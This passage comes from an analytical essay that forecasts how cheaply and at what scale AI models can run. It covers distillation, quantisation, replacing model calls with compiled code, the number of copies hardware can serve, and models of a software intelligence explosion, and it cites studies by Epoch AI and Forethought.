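Better teaching methods can reduce these losses. *MIND* (2026) lets a student learn from several styles of reasoning, chosen to suit its current ability, and reports an average gain of about 3 points on tests outside the training data, which is small compared with the gaps above. An owner who wants to know what a student has lost should test it on unfamiliar tasks and check abilities that ordinary scores leave out. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) suggests measuring whether the student can check its own work, recognise its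 limits and tell when a problem needs longer reasoning.

### Storing the weights in fewer bits

The owner can also shrink a model by rounding its weights, which is called quantisation and doesn't require training a new model. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. The software divides the weights into small groups and picks a scale for each. If a group's 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel.

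Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four bits. If reading from memory is the only limit on speed, the smaller version can run up to four times faster. If the owner already uses the best number of chips, Erdil's formula gives a speedup of only about 1.6 times, the cube root of four, because the exchanges between chips take as long as before.

Models generally lose very little quality at eight bits per weight, somewhat more at four and a lot below that, though this varies with the model and the rounding method. Many owners have already reduced their models this way. The Kimi model on Cerebras hardware uses four bits per weight, so cutting it to one bit would shrink it only another fourfold and would probably damage it seriously.

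### When code can do the job instead

The largest savings come from using no model at all. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes systems in which a language model runs once to write a program that handles every later case. The program must pass checks before use to confirm that it is secure, has valid syntax, runs and produces accurate output.

Suppose a company wants to sort a million invoices by date, and its suppliers write dates in many different styles. The following figures are invented. The model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 200 tokens per call, whether it compares two invoices or reads the date on one.

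- The model could compare invoices in pairs. An efficient sorting method needs about n log₂ n comparisons for n records, or about 20 million here.
- It could read each date once and write it in a standard form. An ordinary sorting routine would then finish the job in about a second.
- It could write a program that recognises the common date styles. Writing and testing the program uses 500,000 tokens, and a person spends four hours, at $50 an hour, reviewing it and checking 1,000 results. The program sets aside the 1% of invoices that it can't read, and the model reads those.

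| Method | Tokens, first million invoices | Cost, first million | Cost, each later million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model compares pairs | 4 billion | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Model reads every date | 200 million | $200 | $200 |
| Model writes a program | 2.5 million | $202.50 | $2 |

On the first million invoices, the program saves no money compared with having the model read every date, because a person has to check the program. A careful company would also check a sample of the model's readings, which would make the comparison more favorable to the program. After ten million invoices, the program has cost about $220, and the model would have cost $2,000. By Amdahl's law, the program can never cut the cost by more than a factor of 100, because the exceptions, 1% of the invoices, still go to the model.

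The program's undetected mistakes are more worrying than the invoices it sets aside. It may read 3/4/2026 as March 4 when the supplier meant April 3, and it won't set that invoice aside. If this happens on one invoice in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of including no such mistake. However, the program makes the same mistake on every such invoice, so once somebody notices it, a single repair is enough. A model's mistakes are more scattered and harder to correct.

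A task suits fixed code if it recurs often, its inputs come in a limited number of forms, and somebody can write down the rule and check the result. Copying figures between systems and calculating tax usually qualify. Deciding whether a complaint is serious or a contract clause is unusual takes judgement each time, because the answer depends on wording and circumstances that nobody listed in advance. A task can also stop being suitable, for example when a supplier changes its forms.

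Most office work combines steps that need reasoning with steps that ordinary code can do. In *LLM-as-Code* (2026), an ordinary program controls the whole job and calls the model only for the reasoning steps. The program can have the model select the next stage, then run the matching branch. For an open-ended job, such as looking for security flaws in code, the model selects each step while the program limits the number of steps and controls when the job ends. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) divides the work the same way.

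Engineers don't have to decide on this division in advance. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a system that lets agents solve operational problems by reasoning, records what they do, and turns proven solutions into fixed procedures. According to the paper, a job uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents run it, 1,000 to 5,000 when a program runs it and calls the model for particular steps, and none when the procedure is fully fixed. These ranges describe whole classes of work, so the implied tenfold reduction from the mixed approach is rough. According to *AgentPRO* (2026), a tool called TraceCompiler also converts records of agents' work into mostly fixed procedures that leave a few decisions to a model.

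Of the sources of speed so far, this one comes closest to the million-fold gain in the reading-group argument. But replacing four billion tokens with a second of sorting speeds up only the date sorting, and the intelligent program is no faster at anything else. A forecaster can count the gain for routine tasks but not for research, where the agent's next problem is usually new.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

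Distillation, quantisation and better training all help later models match earlier ones with less computation. Researchers' estimates of the combined effect differ widely.

| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | computation to train a model of a given capability | about 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | the same, including distilled models | 16 to 60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | price of running a test at a given score | 5 to 10 |
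| Gundlach and colleagues, software only | computation for the same work | about 3 |
| Zhu | list price per token at a given capability | about 1.7 |
| Zhu | price per completed task | no fall established |

The first two estimates concern training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability C. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is the computation used in training, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 per year. With k at 0.168, the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

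exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, because it came from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family alone gives a factor of about 4, and using another gives 20. If extra computation adds little capability, the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods.

The much higher figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures something different. The paper takes the first model to reach each level of capability and measures how quickly later models reached the same level with less training. It includes small models that learned from large ones, which Ho and colleagues left out. These small models can need very little training of their own because someone else has already trained the large ones.

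The results also depend heavily on the capability level chosen, ranging from a factor of 2 per year to about 30,000 in the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A critic in the comments thought this spread made the method unreliable, and that later models may be better prepared for the tests. The author forecast a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The critic forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year for one capability level, so they disagreed more about the method than about what would happen.

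These figures measure savings in training, not in running a model. A model's size, and so its computation per token, tends to grow with the square root of its training computation. By that rule, a sixfold fall in training computation reduces computation per token by a factor of about 2.4, and a 60-fold fall reduces it by a factor of about 8.

The 2.4 is close to the 3.2 estimated directly from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on the science test and 11.7 on AIME. To isolate the effect of software, they looked only at models that anyone may download and run, because competition keeps their profit margins low. For those models, the yearly factor on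 the science test was 4.6. Removing the yearly improvement in hardware, a factor of about 1.4, left 3.2.

Programming was the least certain case, with only 13 data points. The central estimate was that the price fell by a factor of 4.7 per year, but the data are also consistent with no fall.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. At constant capability, the list price per token fell about 40% per year, or by a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable treatments of the data give factors from 1.4 to 2.4. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap new models went on sale, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

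The two studies differ partly because Zhu averages over models across the market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best bargains. When Gundlach and colleagues include every downloadable model, their factor on the science test drops from 4.6 to 1.2. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model therefore sees prices fall much faster than the market average.

The price per token can also mislead if models use more or fewer tokens than before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 an OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them, and in December a newer model needed 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but writing about an eighth as many tokens may also have saved a lot of time.

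There is little evidence about completed tasks in general. Zhu withdrew an earlier finding about the price per task because he had applied token counts from a single date in 2026 to every earlier month. He also reports that Emberson and Roodman, writing for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given performance fell thirteenfold per year, but he says his data can't test this.

All of these estimates depend on tests. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and to do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may be faster than the decline for real work.

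### Cheap copies and an expensive frontier

A smaller copy of today's best model may seem less worthwhile next year, when people compare it with a better large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. The leading models were larger and reasoned at greater length, which outweighed the savings.

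A smaller model with last year's ability at a tenth of the price offers little to anyone who has to beat a rival, such as a company that sells the most capable model or a team defending computers against attackers who have the latest one. It is more useful for jobs with a fixed standard. If the smaller model can already sort invoices or translate code correctly, the release of a better model doesn't make it any worse at those jobs.

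When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the model constant, about half of the progress on the science test disappeared, but most of the progress in mathematics and programming remained. At one point, a model that cost 10 cents to run on the AIME mathematics test matched the score a $1 model had achieved three months earlier.

The speed-up argument also concerns a fixed standard, because it is about what happens to the first program that can do what people do. That program would become cheaper to run even if its successors were more expensive. The reading-group commenter allowed two years for a thousandfold fall in price, but it would take three years at a factor of 10 per year, more than four at a factor of 5, and over thirteen at Zhu's rate. The price could also stop falling sooner. Epoch AI thinks that models below some size probably can't be good general agents, no matter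 how well their teachers train them.

### The factor for a smaller model

A forecaster can assume that software alone multiplies throughput at a fixed capability by about 3 per year, with 1.5 to 8 as a reasonable range. This factor already includes gains from distillation, fewer bits per weight, better ways of running models and the earlier factor of 1 to 2 for better code. Anyone who applies it for more than two or three years is assuming that models can keep shrinking without losing that capability.

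Serial speed improves less if the saving comes from a smaller model. By the square-root rule, a model a third as large runs about 1.7 times as fast, which would cut the ten-hour task to about 7.5 hours. If the new model instead writes a third as many tokens at the same speed, generation takes a third as long, cutting the task to six hours. A factor of 1.5 to 3 per year therefore seems reasonable, provided the new model succeeds as often as the old one. For routine work that recurs often, replacing most of the model's steps with code can cut the tokens about tenfold, and the share of exceptions limits any further saving.

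## How many copies the existing hardware could run

The number of copies that can run at once comes from one division:

copies = total throughput ÷ tokens per second that each copy needs

The number of copies is hard to estimate because throughput depends on the model, how much text each copy has to read, and how fast each copy runs. By the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, the same 128 chips could run about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens per second each, or a single copy at 776.

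### A trillion-weight model on the newest racks

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, the trillion-weight model that Cerebras also serves. At the end of 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The study assumes all of them sit in racks of 72.

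Take one GB200 rack serving B users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The arithmetic for reading and writing takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user in total, or 1.5B for the batch. The rack also has to read 500 gigabytes of weights from memory for each of the 1,000 tokens, which takes about 869 milliseconds however many users there are. Reading each user's KV cache adds half a millisecond. The rack can do arithmetic for some users while it fetches data for others, so the time for the batch is the larger of

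1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 869 users. Adding users raises total output up to that point, after which arithmetic limits the rack to about 670,000 tokens per second.

Real racks are slower than Epoch AI's calculation suggests. Epoch AI compared it with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Communication and other delays added about 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections and speculative decoding, the estimate for a rack is 400,000 tokens per second. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest test run used much less than a full rack.

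Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest pace that users accept. At that pace, one rack runs about 11,400 copies, or 160 per chip. The totals for all the racks depend heavily on how much text a copy reads:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
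| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

From the first row to the last, the text gets 16 times longer and the number of copies falls by a factor of 40. The drop is steeper because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so part of the work of reading grows with the square of the text's length.

The middle row is closest to a coding agent's average request. The last row is probably too low for agents with long histories, because the study treats every request as new, so a copy rereads all 128,000 tokens each time it writes 1,000. A real agent keeps its cache between steps and reads only what has been added. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that accounts for this. It replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the hardware can no longer give each one 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second. Nvidia claims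 that at 180 tokens per second per agent, its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips.

An owner who accepts slower copies can run more of them, until memory runs out. At 35 kilobytes of cache per token, a copy with 128,000 tokens of text needs about 4.5 gigabytes. The racks have enough memory for about 170 million such copies, rather than 14 million. But the copies would share the same 500 million tokens per second, so each would write only about three tokens per second.

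Agents also spend time waiting, for example for a test to finish. The agent in the ten-hour task generates tokens for six of those hours, so hardware that can generate tokens for 170 million copies at once could run about 285 million of these agents, provided it can store the caches of the ones that are waiting.

The number of copies also depends on model size. On short texts, the same hardware would run roughly a tenth as many copies of a model that used ten times as many weights per token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi. A later estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that all the memory that chip makers will ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open ones.

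### From tokens to human work

To compare copies with people, a forecaster has to assume how many tokens replace a day of human work. This is the weakest assumption in all the published estimates.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first is based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. The second is based on usage. ChatGPT sent around four billion messages a day, which suggests about 20 trillion tokens once business customers are included. The two estimates agree fairly well, and the article settles on 19 trillion tokens per day.

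It then converts tokens to workers in two ways, and these disagree:

- People think at around 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal 80 million workers.
- On software tasks that the research group METR had timed with human programmers, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour that a person would need. At that rate, OpenAI had 2.4 to 24 million workers.

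Combining the two gives 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, and would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI puts the gap between this and its own estimate at 500-fold, but its figures imply about 70-fold.)

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, follow the same method. Their main text states that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. The supplement gives the calculation. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens per day, and a day of research takes about 5 × 10⁵, so

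10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, which gives 2 to 200 million, and "at least millions" is the bottom of that range.

The figure of 500,000 tokens is the average output of models in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. But a model doesn't necessarily achieve in eight hours what a person does, and a top researcher presumably achieves more than an average one. The calculation therefore assumes expert-level ability and estimates only how many such experts the chips could run.

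Current usage provides a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents per day in October, at list prices. According to the compute-crunch study, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, including the cost of the text it reads. If OpenAI's prices are similar, $2,400 buys about 40 million tokens, equivalent to the work of 80 researchers at Chan and colleagues' rate. But the agents seem unlikely to do that much work, since the same OpenAI report gives their success rate as 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

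If all 40 million tokens instead do the work of one extra researcher, OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens per day amount to 250,000 researchers, an eighth of Chan and colleagues' lower bound. That is still far more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at all the leading AI companies. The number of tokens needed to match one researcher may also fall, since newer models have sometimes needed far fewer tokens for the same problem.

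### Earlier forecasts, looked back on

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast what a large language model would be like in 2030. He expected the organisation that trained it to have enough computing power for its copies to do as much work as a person would do in 1.8 million years, with each copy working about five times as fast as a person. The number of copies depends on how long they run. At that speed, 360,000 copies would finish the work in a year, and 1.8 million would finish it in about ten weeks.

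Today's models already run faster than Steinhardt forecast. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks at about 8 tokens per second. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service runs at 54, more than six times as fast as a person, and its Ultrafast mode is about 90 times as fast as a person. The 7 million workers in the October 2025 estimate would finish 1.8 million years of work in about three months. Steinhardt's numbers therefore look too low, although at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval OpenAI would fall well short of them. But he was forecasting the capacity to run a 2030 system, and today's agents fail most half-day research tasks, so they can't yet do those years of work.

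AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. That is roughly 660 million tokens per second in total, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's GB200 and GB300 racks on long texts. The forecast would require very large combined gains from specialised chips and more efficient programs.

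| Estimate | Hardware | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | the developer's own | 1.8 million years of human-speed work, at 5 times human speed |
| AI 2027, for late 2027 | 6% of one leading company's | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 20 million researchers (2 to 200 million) |
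| Epoch AI, May 2026 | the world's GB200 and GB300 chips | 14 to 570 million copies at 35 tokens per second |

The last row is the easiest to check because it is the only one that counts copies without converting them into an equivalent number of people or assuming a more capable future system.

### Is there an overhang now?

A hardware overhang, a stock of computers that exists before there is a program that can use it, has occurred before. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when factories made close to 100 million graphics chips per year, mostly for games. Manufacturers could easily adapt those chips and factories to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, so using up that overhang took years of manufacturing as well as repurposing existing machines.

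In 2026, buyers mostly report a shortage of computing power. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon raised one of its H100 rental prices from $5.19 to $5.97 per hour between August and October, although the chip dates from 2022 and old chips normally get cheaper. Manufacturers can't quickly make more chips, partly because memory is limited. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Electricity is another limit, which is why Artificial Analysis ranks hardware by agents per megawatt.

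The compute-crunch study reports that the number of tokens AI providers process has been growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to produce them, for a fixed model, grows 3.4-fold. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will almost triple each year.

How soon that matters depends on current demand, and estimates of it differ. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, counting both the text that models read and what they write. In the 25,000-token setting, the GB200 and GB300 racks could handle about 156 billion tokens of both kinds per second, so the world's traffic would use about 3% of their capacity. If present trends continue, demand would take more than three years to fill the rest.

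Epoch AI also estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple can, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is two thirds of the racks' capacity in the same setting, and demand would exceed that capacity within about five months. With 128,000-token texts, the upper figure is already eight times what the racks can produce.

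Several things could explain why companies ration access even though the racks have this much theoretical capacity. The models customers want are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, most customers work at the same hours, and chips can't serve users while they're training models. I think the shortage is mainly of capacity for the largest models at a few companies, rather than of AI chips in general.

The clearest way to run more copies on existing hardware is to use the chips now used for training. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments. If the company used all of it to run models, it could run about 2.3 times as many copies. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so taking over everyone else's chips would let them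 run another 3 to 5 times as many. If all three divide their chips as OpenAI does, the two changes together would allow roughly ten times as many copies, a hundredth of the 1,000-fold increase that the reading-group commenter expected from a government with money to spend. A small developer with few chips of its own would have more room to expand.

### Why the cost of the first version matters

Whether a new program faces a shortage or an overhang of hardware depends mostly on how much one copy needs. According to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, the world's data centers hold about 20 million AI chips, and Epoch AI expects the number to double roughly every nine months. Together, these chips could run 200 copies of the first intelligent program if each copy needs 100,000 chips to think as fast as a person, or 20 million copies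 if each needs one chip.

These chips are already in use, so the program's owner would also have to outbid their current users. At $5.97 per chip-hour, a copy that needs 100,000 chips costs about $600,000 per hour, and hardly anyone would pay that for the work of one researcher. A copy that needs a single chip costs about $6 per hour, which is less than almost any expert charges. Its owner could profitably outbid people who use chips for less valuable work, until competition drove up the price. Existing data centers are therefore a hardware overhang only if the program is cheap to run. However much the owner offered, it wouldn't get all the chips, because rival developers would keep theirs and governments might restrict who could buy.

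The cost of running the first version also depends on what delayed it. If its builders knew the method and were waiting for hardware, they will finish the program as soon as they can afford to run it, which leaves little for extra copies. If they had plenty of hardware but lacked the method, the world will have kept building chips in the meantime, and the first version may be cheap to run from the start.

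Language models are an intermediate case, because training one takes so many chips that its owner has enough left afterwards to run a great many copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that OpenAI's chips could run something like 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 words per second each. The reasoning is easy to reproduce. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generating text takes about two. Chips that process D tokens in T seconds of training can therefore generate up to

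3D / T

tokens per second with the same model, if they work as efficiently. The size of the model cancels out, since a larger one is more expensive to train and to run in the same proportion. With invented figures of 30 trillion tokens and 90 days, the chips could generate about 12 million tokens per second, enough for 330,000 copies at 35 each. Generating text usually leaves more of the arithmetic idle than training does, so the real number would be lower.

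This reserve can disappear if the first capable system has to reason at length. If it needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person's line of thought, the 330,000 copies would do the work of 330 people. That could well happen, because the cost of running the best available model has been rising several-fold per year. The shortage would last only until distillation and better methods made the same ability cheaper.

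### Capacity to carry forward

A starting estimate for one leading developer today is about 10 trillion tokens per day, equivalent to 3.3 million copies each writing 35 tokens per second around the clock. Moving the company's chips from training to running models would roughly double that. A factor of 10 is a reasonable upper limit on the gain from taking over existing chips elsewhere.

After that, growth depends on new chips. The world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI expects slower growth. It also reports that Epoch AI's method overestimated real throughput about twofold in a test of a GB300 running the newer Kimi K3. A factor of 3 to 4 per year seems reasonable. This factor assumes an unchanged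 model, so a forecaster may multiply it by the factor of about 3 per year for software. The number of copies at a fixed capability would then grow roughly tenfold per year.

The agent in the ten-hour task writes about 1.2 million tokens at 54 per second, so the developer's 10 trillion tokens a day are enough for about 8.5 million such tasks. Ten times the hardware would allow 85 million a day, but each would still take ten hours.

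## Whether faster AI speeds up the next rewriting

If the number of copies grows about tenfold per year, better software accounts for a factor of 3. That factor assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the present pace. The pace could rise if the copies do the research themselves, because each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, who then find the next improvement sooner.

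In the reading-group commenter's argument, human engineers do all the rewriting. If the rewritten program instead did the next rewriting, a modest first gain could lead to a very large one. Successive gains could also shrink until the process stops, because improvements get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of the software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed stock of chips can run. A common model says that

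dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how fast A rises, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r is higher if additional researchers speed up the work a lot, and lower if improvements quickly get harder to find.

Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and A rises to infinity at a particular date, where its graph has a vertical asymptote.

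Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the three cases by counting research papers. At first the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper per month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. The next steps depend on how many papers each further doubling takes:

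| Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r | AI researchers after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 6, 18 … | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 0.4 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 2, 2 … | 1 | 64 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 … | 2, 1.5, 1.1 … | 1.4 | infinitely many, after 8 months |

In all three cases, each doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the work required.

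### Estimates of the returns to research

Most studies estimate a slightly different number, the returns to research, which is how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Many papers call this r too. The returns equal λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add to the pace of progress and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. The exponent in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same.

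Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If AI systems took over all the research now, and the first doubling took 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

By the same arithmetic, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months, only two months later. The equation must therefore stop being accurate at some point, but forecasters can't use it to work out when.

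The estimates are also weak. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are consistent with a loop that dies out. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. They measured how efficiently developers train models, but the number of AI programs that can do research depends on how efficiently models run. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have come from the additional chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones.

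A longer calculation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows how much depends on judgement. It starts from returns of 1.4, an estimate for image recognition, and adjusts them five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Returns after it |
| --- | --- |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
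| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger machines to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up easy improvements before AI takes over | 1.2 |

Leaving out any one of the last three would raise the final figure well above 1.2, and leaving out either of the first two would lower it below 1. Forethought uses a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

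A loop below the threshold could still produce large gains before progress became slow. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After these five doublings, in under a year, the chips would run about 30 times as many researchers as at the start.

### Three years of progress in one

The same Forethought paper forecasts how far the loop would go, starting from the day when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol already runs faster than that on Cerebras hardware, so today's systems lack the ability rather than the speed.

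The company now has 900 times as much research labour, but progress speeds up by much less because experiments also need computing power, which the model holds fixed. The pace therefore rises only with the square root of labour. Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times faster. Having 30 times as many copies makes it only 2.8 times faster, because copies working side by side duplicate some of each other's work.

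Together, these give a factor of 15. Forethought also used surveys of researchers, which gave factors of 10 to 28, though one survey had only five respondents. It settled on a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

The model then repeatedly draws random values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of what software can do. The returns fall to zero as software approaches those limits. The model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress, at recent rates, fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years do. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to additional computing power, so three years of overall progress amount to six years of software progress.

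To fit six years into one, software has to improve six times as fast as before on average. The median initial speed-up of 8 already exceeds that. At the median values, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates from there. The forecast of three years therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up. The loop matters more for the forecast of ten years, which requires an average speed-up of 20.

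The objection that the reading-group commenter faced applies to that jump too, because earlier, less capable AI systems will have made many of the easy improvements before any system can replace every researcher. Forethought accepts this and ran a version in which AI's help increases gradually over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at about 60%, and the chance of ten years in one rose to about 30%. But that version also assumed higher returns and more distant limits, so it doesn't show the effect of gradual progress alone.

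Forethought says its estimate of the distance to the limits is mostly guesswork. It estimates that a person uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn everything up to adulthood, and assumes that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10²⁸, so AI could become 10,000 times more efficient before it learns as well as a person. Forethought then multiplies this by a further 10,000 to 10 billion to account for better data and algorithms than the brain has. The forecast also assumes that nobody slows the research down to check whether it is safe.

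### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

A million AI researchers with no chips left for experiments would have many ideas and no way to test most of them. This would matter less if careful thought could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether it can, using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which economists use to describe how easily one input replaces another.

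Suppose that labour and computing power count equally at first, and labour then grows 1,000-fold while computing power stays fixed. Effective research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58 and 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and no amount of additional labour could make it more than double.

Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each case:

- If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as before.
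- If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research effort, so the returns have to be higher.
- If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers alone would produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Forethought assumes the middle case, in which labour's share is one half. Halving Ho and Whitfill's returns of 1.2 to 1.9 accordingly gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold of 1. Forethought's own median stays above 1 because it includes capability gains that Ho and Whitfill's figures leave out.

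To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. For each 1% that wages rose relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.58%. This figure is the estimate of σ, and it means that labour and computing power replace each other easily.

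The other calculation gives the opposite answer. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a big one. It therefore counts only experiments near that size. Models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Yet in the data the companies didn't replace experiments with staff, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

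Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company and year, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The more optimistic estimate is fragile too, since it falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently.

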